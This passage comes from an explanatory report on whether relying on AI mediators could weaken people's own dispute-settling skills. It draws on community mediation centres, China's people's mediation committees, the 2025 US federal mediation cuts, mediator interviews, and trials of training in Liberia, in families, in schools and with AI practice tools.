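The study's findings on dependence are more relevant to the question of withdrawal. It identified 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance on the AI. In the most severe group, people consulted it before almost every action and were distressed at the thought of reaching their message limit. Many of them were already in crisis, with little other support. This shows that some people feel they can't cope without a chatbot, but a single conversation can't show whether they coped better before using one.

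### What the software replaced

Suppose that the residents of Ruth's estate take 30 quarrels a year to an app. The app may have replaced 25 conversations and prompted five claims that people would otherwise have kept to themselves, or it may have replaced five conversations and prompted 25 such claims. Its records would show 30 cases either way. They would also omit the quarrels that neighbours still settle between themselves, which give a community most of its practice.

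Formal ODR seems mostly to have replaced going to court or doing nothing. In British Columbia, small claims up to C$5,000 used to go to the provincial court, and condominium disputes often had to go to the province's Supreme Court, which cost more than most of them were worth. Without ODR, eBay's buyers and the few Europeans who got anywhere with the EU platform would usually have had no practical remedy. In such cases people lose little practice at settling disputes themselves, and they may gain some where the software includes a negotiation stage.

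Chatbots are more likely than tribunals to replace talking, because people use them earlier. Ruth can go to a tribunal only once Daniel has turned her down, or at least ignored her, but she can ask a chatbot while she is still deciding whether to say anything. People also keep the fewest records at that stage. Researchers could ask a sample of residents to keep diaries of their quarrels, noting whom they spoke to first and what they would have done without AI. Those guesses would not be very reliable, but even a rough answer would be more useful than another count of conversations.

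The companies could also learn more from data they already have. eBay has a record of whether each of a buyer's disputes ended in agreement or went to a decision, and in what order. It could therefore repeat, with millions of people, the test that Butler and Ehrenberg ran on about 120 pairs of New York bargainers. Even if the test revealed a narcotic effect, in which getting a decision once makes people more likely to seek one again, it would not show that buyers had become less able to settle disputes themselves. They may simply have learned that asking eBay to decide gets them a refund.

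## What happened to community mediation

If their AI mediator failed, Ruth and Daniel could turn to the volunteers at a community mediation centre, provided their town still had one. The American evidence on whether such centres are dying out is mixed, and their troubles began long before people had chatbots.

### Relief for courts or justice for neighbours

*State of Community Mediation 2019* (Washington, Mawn and Shedd, 2019) traces the US movement to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which set up a federal service to help settle racial disputes. Local programmes spread in the late 1960s and 1970s. In 1976 a national conference on public dissatisfaction with the courts led to Neighborhood Justice Centers in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles, which were meant to settle minor cases faster and more cheaply than a judge could. San Francisco's Community Boards, founded the same year, had the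 more ambitious aim of getting neighbours to handle their own conflicts without the courts.

In their official evaluation of the three justice centres (1980), Royer Cook, Janice Roehl and David Sheppard found that Atlanta and Kansas City, which took many referrals from courts and police, handled far more cases than Los Angeles, which relied more on residents to come forward. People seldom brought a quarrel to a mediator unless someone in authority sent them, and centres have depended on the courts for cases ever since.

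### Growing and shrinking at the same time

There seems to be no continuous national count of centres, volunteers and cases. The best snapshot is a survey by Washington and colleagues, who asked 127 centres in the United States and Canada in autumn 2018 how they had changed since 2015.

| Since 2015 | Centres with more | Centres with no change | Centres with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 30% | 32% | 38% |
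| Cases | Nearly half | One in five | One in three |
| Budget | Over two in five | One in five | Nearly two in five |

In a 2018 survey, more centres had lost volunteers than gained them, but more had gained cases than lost them. These figures may be too optimistic, because centres that had already closed could not respond. They also count a centre that lost one volunteer the same as one that lost forty. The national association ran a similar survey for a 2011 report, but it extrapolated its results to the whole field, so the two surveys can't be compared directly.

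Some of the missing volunteers had become paid staff. One centre told Washington and colleagues that it now hired many of its best volunteers to work part-time in courts and schools, where cases were getting more complex. A paid mediator probably gets more practice than a volunteer, so the town may end up with better mediators but fewer residents who know how to mediate. Other people said they had no time to volunteer or were burnt out.

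An average programme has 50 active volunteers, who each give about 35 hours a year and stay for four years. If a quarter leave every year and nobody replaces them, 12 will be left after five years. A programme could therefore shrink quickly if residents stopped signing up because they expected AI to mediate instead.

According to the Michigan Community Dispute Resolution Program's *2024 Annual Report*, 16 centres managed 15,724 cases that year and served 43,483 people. The caseload had fallen, partly because in late 2023 the courts took back the pretrial eviction hearings that the centres had taken on during the pandemic. The drop alone is therefore not enough to show that people in Michigan had lost interest in mediation.

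"Cases managed" also overstates how much mediation took place. Michigan's volunteers gave 8,739 hours in 2024, and an average mediation lasted 1.3 hours. They could have held at most about 6,700 sessions, even if they had spent every hour mediating and always worked alone. Many of them spent time on outreach, training or office work instead. Paid staff presumably handled some of the other cases, and some never reached a session.

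Michigan has about ten million people, so the centres served about one resident in 230. About 250 people working 35 hours each would account for the volunteer hours. The centres' growth or decline can't have made much difference to how the average resident handles a quarrel. Most people who settle their disputes do so without any centre, so if AI weakens their ability to do that, figures for community mediation won't show it.

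Disputes between neighbours make up a minority of the centres' work. In Michigan, landlord, neighbourhood, property and real estate disputes together made up 11% of the cases resolved in 2024, while contracts, small claims and other civil cases made up 39% and family cases 27%. In Nebraska, parenting plans were 42% of the caseload in the year to June 2025, according to the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Office of Dispute Resolution Annual Report*. A "general/community" category, which included small claims, workplace and special education disputes, made up 16%. Courts referred 43% of Nebraska's cases, lawyers referred 22%, and the people involved or their friends brought only 18%.

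Some programmes have stayed close to the original idea. In California, the City of Mountain View's *Mountain View Mediation Program* has offered residents free mediation for 50 years. Unlike most centres, it has the support of a city government.

### Why centres close

Mediation centres that depend on court referrals can lose money on each case, as has happened in Virginia. *Virginia mediation centers challenged by stagnant court payments* (Hagi, April 2026) reports that the state pays $120 for most court-ordered mediations. The fee was $100 in 2000 and has risen once since, about ten years ago. At the Fairfield Center in Harrisonburg, it covers about half the cost of a mediation. The centre therefore loses about $120 on each court case, and its shortfall grows with the number of referrals. At 400 cases a year, the shortfall would be about $48,000.

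Six Virginia centres have closed for lack of money: two in Richmond, two in Woodstock, and one each in Norfolk and Fredericksburg. Seven remain. Judges referred nearly 8,800 cases in the last fiscal year, about a third fewer than in 2019, although the number has been recovering since the pandemic. Fairfield's court caseload has held steady, which its board president, Noel Levan, attributes to local judges who believe in mediation. If those judges retired, the centre could lose much of its work without any change in what residents wanted.

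Grants are no more secure. A four-year federal programme for young offenders and pupils in Nebraska ended in 2025. It had brought the state's six centres 1,819 referrals in just over three years. One centre in the 2018 survey lost 40% of its county funding and had to seek new grants, two of which it won.

Maryland tries to protect its centres from this sort of dependence. The *FY2026 Special Grant Conditions for Community Mediation Performance Funding* (2024), issued by MACRO, the state judiciary's mediation office, require established centres to raise money from outside the courts, take cases from many sources and teach residents about resolving conflict. But the office pays mainly for cases. A centre earns three points for a mediation session, two for coaching one person through a conflict, and one for each private conversation meant to bring someone into mediation. A talk at the library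 earns no points, and coaching can supply no more than a fifth of a centre's total. Human mediators paid by the case have little reason to teach, and the same would be true of an AI company.

Private funders sometimes pay directly for teaching. The foundation of JAMS, a dispute resolution company, used its 2025 grants to pay centres to train elected officials and community leaders to handle conflict.

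AI has played no visible part in any of this. The volunteers in the 2018 survey left years before ChatGPT appeared. Virginia's trouble comes from a fee that has not kept up with inflation, and Michigan's fall came partly from the end of a pandemic scheme. People may now be taking some quarrels to chatbots instead of a centre, but nobody seems to have measured this, and centres receive so few neighbour disputes that the effect would be hard to see.

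AI could later hurt the centres by reducing their income. If Virginia's courts began sending small claims and parenting plans to an AI mediator that cost a few dollars a case, the centres would lose the work that pays for their rent and phones. Ruth and Daniel might still prefer to sit down with a volunteer, but the office would have closed because divorcing parents no longer used it.

It is also unclear what Norfolk and Fredericksburg lost when their centres closed, because no study appears to have followed the residents. A researcher could compare small claims, eviction filings and police calls about neighbours in those cities with the same records in similar places that kept a centre. If the closures made no difference to these figures, residents either handled their disputes themselves or put up with them, and only interviews could show which. The centres handled so few disputes that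 a town might hardly notice a closure in ordinary times, but might badly miss the mediators if it ever needed many of them at once.

### Who learned from Community Boards

San Francisco's Community Boards is the best place to study whether mediation teaches people anything, because its founder, Raymond Shonholtz, intended it to. A small panel of trained residents hears each case. The two sides first tell the panel what happened, then talk to each other, try to acknowledge what the other has said, and work out an agreement. Ruth would have to explain herself to Daniel in front of several neighbours, and the neighbours would have to get her to do it without taking over.

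Frederic DuBow led a long evaluation of the programme in the 1980s. Its results appeared with essays by other scholars in *The Possibility of Popular Justice* (1993), edited by Sally Engle Merry and Neal Milner. The volunteers seem to have gained the most. Many felt they had become better at listening and at handling conflict at home and work, and they formed a close community among themselves. Disputants who went through a hearing were often satisfied with it, but there was much less evidence that they or the surrounding neighbourhoods handled later quarrels differently.

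The volunteers' own reports of improvement are weak evidence of learning, partly because people who chose to join may have been working on these skills anyway. But the difference between volunteers and disputants makes sense. A disputant has one hearing, when she is upset and wants to win. A volunteer gets weeks of training, then repeatedly watches other people's quarrels with colleagues who discuss what worked.

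If that is right, AI does most damage when it replaces human mediators. Ruth and Daniel might learn about as little from an AI mediator as from a panel, but the neighbours who would have sat on the panel would not be there to learn anything. If AI instead helped Ruth prepare for a hearing and people still sat on the panel, the programme would keep the part that seems to have taught the most.

### China's mediators lost their cases before their numbers fell

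China has official records of community mediation on a much larger scale. Its people's mediation committees, which are groups of residents attached to villages and urban neighbourhoods, have had national rules since 1954. They handle the same kinds of dispute as Western centres, such as family rows, noise, debts and boundaries, but their mediators, often local officials or respected elders, tend to tell the parties what they ought to do. In the early 1980s the committees handled around eight million disputes a year, about ten for every civil case in the courts.

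The next three decades brought a decline and a revival. These rounded figures come from China's statistical yearbooks.

| | 1990 | 2001 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes mediated | 7.4 million | 4.9 million | 8.4 million |
| People's mediators | 6.3 million | 7.8 million | 4.7 million |
| New civil cases in the courts | 2.4 million | 3.5 million | 6.1 million |
| Disputes per mediator | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

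Between 1990 and 2001 the committees' caseload fell by a third, while the number of listed mediators rose. By 2001 the average mediator had roughly one dispute every 20 months, which is hardly enough to stay in practice. The number of mediators was therefore a poor measure of the system's health. A town that adopted AI mediation could likewise have a full list of volunteers with almost no cases to mediate.

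The usual explanations for the decline are that people moved to the cities, left the state employers who used to supervise their private lives, and gained access to courts. The government had also encouraged people to use the law. It changed course in the 2000s, as Carl Minzner described in *China's Turn Against Law* (2011). Officials worried about protests and overloaded courts, so they funded mediation and pressed for its use. In 2002 China's highest court gave mediated agreements the force of a contract, and a 2010 law let the parties ask a court to confirm them.

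By 2010 fewer mediators were handling many more disputes. This suggests that a determined state can bring disputes back to an institution within about ten years, though this one had a committee in nearly every village to build on. Virginia would have to start again from nothing in Norfolk.

However, the revival did not bring people back from the courts. Civil cases grew about as fast as mediated disputes, so there were about 1.4 mediated disputes for every new civil case in both 2001 and 2010. Some of the growth may also come mainly from more thorough recording. Local officials had targets to meet, and many places paid mediators by the case, which gave them a reason to record even minor squabbles. We also can't tell from the rise in official mediation whether villagers had become better at settling disputes before an official arrived.

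China has since brought AI into this system. In the late 2010s the province of Zhejiang opened an online platform that gives automated legal advice and estimates the likely outcome, then refers the parties to a human mediator and, if mediation fails, to arbitration or court. Some local governments have added chatbots that suggest terms or draft agreements. Human mediators still have work, but people with a grievance now deal with software first. China would be a good place to study how this affects people's own abilities, because some districts adopted the tools years before others, but no such study seems to exist.

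### A mediation service cut almost overnight

The closest parallel to switching off an AI mediator happened in March 2025 to the human mediators of the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), which has provided free help to unions and employers negotiating contracts since 1947. In the 2024 fiscal year it mediated 2,318 contract negotiations, of which 93.5% settled, and 1,362 grievances (complaints that someone has broken an existing contract), of which 47.2% settled. These figures come from *The Trump administration’s short-sighted attacks on the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labour think tank. They don't show how many of these cases would have settled without a mediator.

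On 14 March, President Trump ordered FMCS to cut everything the law did not require. Judge Arun Subramanian's opinion in *American Federation of Teachers v. Davis* (2025) describes what followed. The acting director first reported that he needed at least 86 of his 123 mediators. Three days later, after meeting with the administration's cost-cutting team, he agreed to keep six. FMCS would then normally help only if the contract covered at least 1,000 workers, or 250 in health care.

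Mediators cancelled sessions already under way. A Bronx school and its teachers' union lost their mediator while negotiating their first contract. An Illinois school district lost its mediator after months of talks, and a Rhode Island hospital lost one while facing a possible strike.

Several states tried to fill the gap. Purifoy (2025), in *States Take on Mediation Burdens After Trump Cuts Labor Agency*, reported that Michigan planned to hire more mediators and that California's state service offered to take on cases from all sectors. Washington passed a law that lets it charge unions and companies for mediation in some strikes. But 19 states had no labour relations agency to expand. Sean Egan, a Michigan labour official, described the difficulty of planning: "we won't know we don't have capacity until we don't have capacity." Private institutions also began offering mediation, as Campbell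 (2025) noted that June in *As Feds' Bargaining Mediator Ails, New Services Emerge*, but small unions and employers often can't afford private mediators. New Mexico's labour board was still getting calls about the missing service in December, according to its *Status of FMCS as of 12/11/2025* (New Mexico PELRB, 2025).

A group of unions and a coalition of 21 states sued, and both won. A judge in Rhode Island ordered the administration to reverse the cuts in May 2025 and ruled against it again in November. Bloomberg Law's *First Circuit Preserves Agency Layoff Freeze as Appeal Dismissed* (2025) reports that the government then dropped its appeal. In December, Subramanian also struck down the size limits.

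The court orders restored only part of the service. FMCS had 143 mediators before Trump took office, and many of those it laid off found other jobs. It had 58 in February 2026 and 60 in July, according to FMCS's *Fast Facts* (2026). After the first court order, it resumed helping all health care employers, but it helped other private employers only if their contracts covered at least 250 workers, and only online. In early 2026 it still offered no grievance mediation or training, but by July it listed both again.

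FMCS's help with arbitration has also become less certain. Before the cuts, it supplied about 10,000 lists of arbitrators a year, according to the unions' lawsuit, AFL-CIO's *Complaint* (2025). Wagner's *Mediation agency finalizes rule allowing denial of arbitrator requests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency gave itself the power to refuse requests for these lists. It now also wants to let the president remove arbitrators from its list, according to Wagner's *Trump could get power to remove arbitrators handling federal worker grievances* (2026). Changes like these can reduce the trust that made people willing to use a service, even if the service survives.

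### Did bargaining get worse?

Nobody seems to have measured whether unions and employers did worse without the mediators. The main harm established in court was delay, which Subramanian accepted as a real injury to the unions.

National strike figures don't show whether the cuts to FMCS led to more strikes. *Major Work Stoppages Signal Active Bargaining Climate* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) reports that 30 major strikes and lockouts began in 2025, well above the average of 17.8 a year since 2006. But federal statistics show 33 in 2023 and 31 in 2024, before the cuts, so 2025 was typical of recent years. The count also includes only stoppages by 1,000 or more workers, and FMCS went on helping bargaining groups of that size. It would not include a wave of strikes at nursing homes and small school districts, which lost their mediators.

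The size limits would make a good natural experiment. For several months, a private employer with 250 workers under a contract could get a federal mediator, but one with 249 could not. Employers just above and just below the limit are otherwise much alike, so a difference in how long they took to reach agreement, or how often their workers went on strike, would probably be due to the mediator. Private employers and unions have to notify FMCS when they want to change or renew a contract, so a list of the cases already exists.

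Such a study would show how much a mediator helps. To test for dependence, researchers would also have to check whether pairs that had always used a mediator did worse without one than pairs that had rarely used one. Even then, as in the studies of New York's police and firefighters, the regular users might just be pairs who get on badly.

The Economic Policy Institute wants the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) restored in full, but recommends discouraging unions and employers from bringing in a mediator too early. Before the cuts, FMCS ran 1,477 training programmes a year, which were especially useful to people negotiating for the first time. If the aim is for unions and employers to negotiate without a mediator, suspending that training may have done more harm than cutting mediation, though the harm would take longer to appear.

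### What mediators think AI will do to them

If an AI mediation service stopped, people would turn to human mediators. Those mediators would be less able to help if they had come to rely on the same AI, because they would lose it at the same time. Three small studies have asked mediators for their opinions, but none tested anyone's skills.

For *AI and Community Mediation*, Stephens (2025) convened a panel of six people, four from North Carolina and two from Maryland, who averaged more than 20 years in community mediation. In early 2024 they read an article, watched videos about AI and took part in a one-hour focus group. They liked the idea of using AI for paperwork and for training, where it could play an angry disputant so that novices could practise. None wanted it to replace the mediator. Asked to sum up her view, Tracee Ford of Community Mediation Maryland chose the word "dependence"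 and said, "What skills do we surrender in the name of efficiency and convenience?"

Another member of the panel, Frances Henderson, wondered whether people would care as much about an agreement if they had picked it from a list that AI wrote. A third argued that only the disputants should come up with ideas, because doing that work commits them to the result. The same worry applies to the jersey experiment, where the AI proposed the trades. But most of the six had barely used AI, and the systems they had in mind were far weaker than today's. Their doubts about whether AI can follow emotion or culture may already be out of date, but their concern about who comes up with the ideas doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

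*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee et al., 2026) reports interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. They had practised for an average of 13.6 years, mostly in workplace, family and business disputes. Sixteen of the 21 wanted an AI that would help during a session without taking over. Eight wanted it to draft agreements, a task that one of them said could take her seven hours.

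A divorce mediator in the study imagined AI running the sessions while she read the transcripts and stepped in only if something went wrong. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI to change mediators' work more than reduce it, because someone has to check the software, explain it to the parties and sometimes overrule it. One of their mediators had already seen an AI suggest a settlement figure that the parties then got stuck on.

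The interviews also suggest that AI could reduce how much mediators learn from one another. American mediators typically get about 40 hours of training, then improvise a good deal and learn from their colleagues. If a mediator who is stuck asks a chatbot rather than a colleague, the colleague never hears about the case. In Henrich's terms, each mediator would have fewer people to learn from, even if the number of mediators stayed the same.

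Sarah Cole, a law professor at Ohio State University, studies deskilling among mediators. In an interview for Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, she said the experienced mediators she meets are sharply divided. Some feel that AI is making them worse at their job. Others love having something to consult, because a mediator works alone and can't turn to a colleague during a break. She is surveying a conference of about 200 mediators and had about 36 replies at the time of the interview. People with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to reply.

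So far these mediators use AI almost entirely to prepare. They have it summarise the two sides' papers or suggest what settlement to propose, sometimes before they have formed a view of their own. Cole thinks even a summary can fix a mediator's idea of a case too early. Several mediators told her preparation now takes longer because they get into long exchanges with the chatbot, so at least some of them are not using it to avoid thinking. Her biggest worry is tools that would read the parties' emotions during a session, because these tools might be wrong and would distract mediators from their own judgement.

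Both groups of mediators could be right about their own skills. A mediator who drafts her own proposal and then asks AI to criticise it gets feedback that mediators rarely receive. One who asks AI for the proposal first may be giving up the practice that made her good. Feeling sharper or duller is poor evidence of whether a mediator's skills have improved or declined. Cole's mediators could test this by each handling two staged disputes without AI, one now and one in two years, assessed by trained observers who don't know which mediators use AI in their work.

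## Trials that teach people to settle disputes

The best evidence on how quickly a town could regain a lost ability to settle disputes comes from rural Liberia, where two civil wars between 1989 and 2003 drove most people from their homes. When they returned, they quarrelled over who owned which house and farm. In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) tested whether a short course could help them settle such quarrels themselves.

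### Eight days of training in Liberia

Officials nominated 246 communities, and 86 of them, chosen at random, got the training. In each of the 86, the UN refugee agency and a Liberian charity invited about 15% of adults to workshops, more than 12,000 people in total. Groups of about 35 met for eight days spread over two months, so that people could practise in between. Two trainers used lectures, discussion and short plays to teach them to approach the other side directly, control their anger, look for terms that suit both sides and mediate for their neighbours. The trainers lived in the villages during the course but seldom mediated disputes themselves. They left when it ended, so the later surveys recorded how people handled disputes without their help.

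The first survey took place about 11 months after the training, on average. *Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2018) reports a second survey after three years.

| | Untrained communities, year 1 | Difference with training | Untrained communities, year 3 | Difference with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with an unresolved land dispute | 7.0% | −2.0 points | 2.4% | +0.2 points |
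| Land disputes resolved by the time of the survey | 68.4% | +7.2 points | 66.8% | −2.4 points |
| Land disputes with threats, damage or violence | 55.4% | −2.4 points | 47.6% | −19.3 points |
| Leaders reporting a witch hunt | 1.5% | +2.3 points | 1.1% | −0.8 points |

After one year, trained communities had about 29% fewer unresolved land disputes and had resolved a larger share of their disputes. There was also a small drop in threats, damage and violence, but it could easily be due to chance. After three years, both advantages in resolving disputes had gone, and the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. However, land disputes in trained communities were then about 41% less likely to involve threats, damage or violence.

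Hartman and colleagues suggest that the training helped people clear a backlog of old disputes, leaving less to gain afterward. An earlier draft by Blattman and colleagues (2013) supports this, since about half of the first-year effect came from people who had lost a house or land in the war. However, a third of land disputes in the untrained communities were still unresolved in the third year, so trained people could still have done better if the training had lastingly improved their ability to reach agreement.

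The second survey also measured skills and norms. People in trained communities scored slightly higher on managing their emotions (by 0.07 standard deviations), no higher on negotiating, and slightly lower on mediating. With seven scores, one or two might differ by chance. Still, the pattern fits the drop in violence. People seem to have kept the habit of staying calm, while any gain in finding terms faded or never happened. If Ruth and Daniel took a course like this, they might stop shouting about the dog but still miss the deal worth 150 points.

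All these results are self-reported, and people who have spent eight days being taught that violence is wrong may be reluctant to admit to it. Hartman and colleagues reply that trained communities also reported things the course had discouraged, and showed no change on several attitudes it had promoted. That makes it less likely, though still possible, that people were just repeating the lessons.

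### People who never took the course

Blattman and colleagues think the training also benefited residents who did not attend. They reason from the number of disputes that trainees could have been involved in. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they had attended, so if disputes arise at random, at least one side had attended in 44% of them (1 − 0.75²). If the course had affected only those disputes, it would have had to settle two-thirds of the ones that would otherwise have gone unresolved to produce the 29% overall reduction in unresolved disputes, which seems like a lot for eight days of training.

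But the 29% is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 6% to 51%. At the lower end, the trainees could easily account for the whole effect.

Interviews with 52 people suggest how the benefits might have spread. Before the training, people usually took a dispute to someone powerful. Afterwards, more of them talked to the other side themselves or stepped in to help friends and relatives. Several mentioned apologising or admitting fault, which nobody had mentioned in interviews before the course or in untrained communities. A village where one adult in four can mediate has spare mediators, which Ruth's street would lack if everyone had relied on the same app.

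Before the course, 41% of these villagers already took an active part in some form of dispute resolution, and 28% had been to an earlier peace workshop. They had not lost their skills by relying on a machine. Two months was enough to make a difference for people like them, but Ruth's grandson, who has never settled a quarrel without a chatbot, would probably need longer.

### What got worse

Witch hunts became more common at first. In the first survey, 3.8% of leaders in trained communities reported one, compared with 1.5% in untrained communities. The course had urged people to keep disputes away from the courts, and some communities may have taken this as permission to carry out their own punishments. The increase was only marginally significant, and it had disappeared by the third year.

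Violent strikes and protests were more common in trained communities in the third year, though the difference was only marginally significant. Hartman and colleagues report a 912% increase, which is a rise of 1.5 percentage points from a base of 0.2%.

The effect on weaker residents is more worrying for anyone who wants neighbours to settle their own disputes. People in trained communities felt slightly less secure in their property. The drop was concentrated among people not related to the town chief, while the chief's relatives felt as secure as before. The researchers had not specified this comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive. But it makes sense, because people without connections have more to gain from a court or any other forum where connections don't count. If Daniel were the landlord's cousin, Ruth might prefer even a mediocre AI mediator to a meeting of the neighbours.

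### Parents who stop acting as judges

The Liberian trainers taught people directly. A mediator might also teach people while helping them with a dispute, and the best tests of this have involved families.

When parents step into a quarrel between their children, they rarely help them to settle it themselves, according to Siddiqui and Ross (2004), in *Mediation as a method of parent intervention in children's disputes*. Suppose Ruth's grandson and his sister both want the same tablet. A parent acting as a judge decides who gets it. A parent trained to mediate follows four steps:

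1. Set ground rules, including that the children are responsible for the solution.
2. Establish what they disagree about and what they already agree on.
3. Get each child to explain how they see it and how they feel.
4. Ask the children to propose solutions and agree on one.

This is facilitative mediation, and the parent's method is what changes, since the parent would have stepped in anyway.

Siddiqui and Ross trained the mothers in half of 48 families to mediate, then asked all the families to discuss a recurring conflict. They found that children in the trained families reasoned more and talked more about emotions, and that the younger ones gained influence. But the mothers were still mediating during these discussions, so the study didn't test whether the children could settle disputes without a mediator.

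Smith and Ross (2007) came closer to the right test by watching siblings negotiate a recurring conflict on their own. They randomly chose which parents to train in another 48 families, with children aged about nine and six on average, and observed the siblings about seven weeks after the last training visit. The children of trained parents were less negative towards each other and understood each other's point of view better. Their parents also reported that the children compromised more often and settled more conflicts themselves.

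*The State of Interventions for Sibling Conflict and Aggression* (Tucker and Finkelhor, 2015) classes the effects in this trial as small, from 0.08 for apologies to 0.49 for conflicts the children resolved. The parents knew whether they had been trained, so their reports may be too favourable. Siblings whose parents were trained got on no better overall than those in the other families.

A later trial of the same method filmed children with their parents present, then without them seven months after the parents' training. With all sessions combined, the children of trained parents were more likely to suggest plans, ask each other for plans and discuss each other's feelings. Younger children also got what they wanted more often.

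These trials are the best evidence that a mediator can leave people better able to settle disputes. They also support the idea that it matters who proposes the terms, because trained parents made fewer suggestions and their children made more. But the parents changed several things at once, so the trials can't show how much the shift in who made suggestions contributed.

Teaching children directly may work at least as well. Tucker and Finkelhor found three trials of this approach. Two of them measured how well the siblings got on, and it improved in both. No trial has compared the two approaches.

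Siblings also get far more practice than neighbours. Young siblings can quarrel up to eight times an hour, so a mediating parent might give them dozens of lessons a week. Ruth may use a mediator once in five years. The University of New Hampshire's *Recommendations for Parents on Managing Sibling Conflict and Aggression* tells parents that children will need less mediation as they learn, which is plausible for a family. The same could happen with Ruth and an AI mediator only if she brought it many of her quarrels, and she would then depend on it heavily for a while.

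Leaving beginners alone can also be a mistake. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) observed families and found that younger pairs of siblings behaved more antagonistically when their parents did nothing. Older pairs were less close when their mothers intervened in any way. These parents chose whether to intervene, so bad sibling relationships may have led the mothers to step in. But the difference between age groups suggests that the right amount of help depends on what people can already do.

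### Pupils and postal workers

For decades, schools have trained pupils to mediate each other's quarrels. David and Roger Johnson, who designed a leading programme of this kind, reviewed the research in 1996. They concluded that pupils learned the procedures and tended to use them, and that teachers then had fewer conflicts to deal with. The last finding is ambiguous, because teachers would also have fewer conflicts to deal with if pupils took their quarrels to another pupil instead, even if the pupils who were quarrelling had learned nothing.

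A better sign would be pupils using these skills where no mediator is on duty. One evaluation followed 27 pupils aged roughly nine to twelve who had six hours of training and then mediated at break for ten weeks. Afterwards they reported fewer conflicts with their siblings at home. This is weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group and relied on the pupils' own reports. But it is consistent with San Francisco's Community Boards, where those who did the mediating seemed to learn the most.

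The best-known success among adults is at the US Postal Service. In 1994 it began offering outside mediators to employees with discrimination complaints, and in the late 1990s it extended the programme, called REDRESS, across the country. According to USPS's *How REDRESS works*, the mediator leads the discussion, while the two sides decide whether and how to resolve the matter. *Mediation at Work* (Bingham, 2003) reports that formal complaints fell from 14,000 in 1997 to under 10,000 in 2002, and that the programme contributed to the drop.

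The fall in formal complaints does not show that supervisors and employees became better at settling disputes. Employees had to complain informally before they could file a formal complaint, and mediation took place between those two steps. In the 22 months from September 1998, mediators took on 17,645 informal disputes, and 80% were resolved, or about 7,700 a year. If half of those resolved disputes would otherwise have become formal complaints, the mediators' work would account for nearly all of the fall.

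Some people surely learned something from mediation. One supervisor called his letter carriers by number, heard in mediation that a carrier found this demeaning, and said he would stop. That may have prevented several later quarrels. Bingham also reports that employees and supervisors communicated better, but this was during mediation, with a third person in the room. To measure unaided skill, the Postal Service could have compared how employees and supervisors handled new disagreements without help before and after mediation.

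### Practising on a machine

People could also use AI to practice before a dispute or between disputes. The strongest trial of this tested *Rehearsal*, a system published by Omar Shaikh and colleagues in 2024 that plays the other person in a conflict.

Ruth could use the system to prepare for talking to Daniel. She would describe the quarrel, type what she planned to say and get a reply from a simulated Daniel. The system sorts what people say in a conflict into appeals to interests (what each side needs), rights (what the rules allow) and power (threats). If Ruth wrote that she would report him to the landlord, it could suggest that she ask why the dog has to stay outside. She could then go back, ask that question instead and see how the conversation changed.

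Shaikh and colleagues tested this with 40 people. Some practised with *Rehearsal*, while others studied a lecture on the same theory. All of them then argued, without the AI's help, with a real person who was working for the researchers. Those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive, escalating tactics than the lecture group and about twice as many cooperative ones.

So the gain carried over from the software to a conversation with a person, as it must for a practice tool to be useful. The study was small, though, and the opponent was a stranger playing a part, whereas Ruth would have to remember the lesson months later while facing a man she dislikes.

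In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for a different skill: writing a proposal that people who disagree can accept.

1. An AI interviewer talks to 90 Americans about their lives and two issues: the minimum wage, and whether companies should hire domestic applicants first.
2. The user writes a policy on one of these issues.
3. A language model predicts from each transcript how far that person would support the policy, from 0 to 100, and the screen shows all 90 in order of support.
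4. The user clicks on a face and hears 60 to 90 seconds of that person's recorded voice explaining their experiences and reasons.
5. The user rewrites the policy, and the model recalculates everyone's support.

Forty-four students used Agora for 30 to 45 minutes. Some had the full version, while the comparison group saw how support was distributed but could not hear anyone's reasons. Students with the full version said they understood others better (averaging 5.60 against 4.72). Their drafts also scored higher for acknowledging opposing views (0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1).

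Both results measure how students performed while using the tool. A student who has just heard from a struggling shop owner can easily mention shop owners in the next draft. Ravi and colleagues did not check whether the students listened better in a later argument with a flatmate. They describe Agora as preparation for deliberating with people, not as a replacement for it.

The scores also rewarded vague writing. Both groups ended with predicted support of about 70% to 75%, although the comparison group's drafts were worse. One student in that group admitted adding words that hid the statement's meaning. A student with the full version concluded that saying less seemed to work better. If an app scored Ruth's messages on how much Daniel would probably approve of them, she might learn to write messages too vague for him to object to.

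Other practice tools have even less evidence. In her Kroc Institute essay, Slachmuijlder also mentions Acquaint, which is for conversations between people from different cultures, and PeaceBot, which coaches people through heated discussions of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but gives no results for either.

### Ways to keep the skills in use

An AI mediator could ask questions before it proposes terms, as the trained parents did. It would ask Ruth what she thinks Daniel wants and what she could offer him, and suggest terms only if they got stuck. This proposal has the best support, from the sibling trials and from the experiments with AI tutors that gave hints. Chwalisz and colleagues recommend something similar for citizens' assemblies, such as privately asking a speaker which value or experience lies behind a view, but have not tested it. Some people, however, will not find a good deal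 by themselves. The AI in the jersey experiment suggested trades far more often than people did, and neighbours may be worse off if an AI mediator makes fewer suggestions.

The app could also require people to try talking first, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Liberian course encouraged people to approach the other side directly, but it taught many other things too, so the trial can't show what this advice achieved. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who worked alone for longer before asking the AI improved more, but they had chosen to do so, and the extra time may not have caused the improvement. The requirement would also need exceptions for people in disputes with a violent neighbour and for beginners who would make the quarrel worse by trying.

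It is hard to say how much regular practice without AI to recommend. Even aviation regulators have no general figure for how much manual flying a pilot needs. The Liberian trial offers a hint that more training helps. The organisers ran 30% to 40% more workshops in 16 of the communities. *Preserving Peace in Rural Liberia through Alternative Dispute Resolution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports a further drop of 1.9 percentage points in violent land disputes there.

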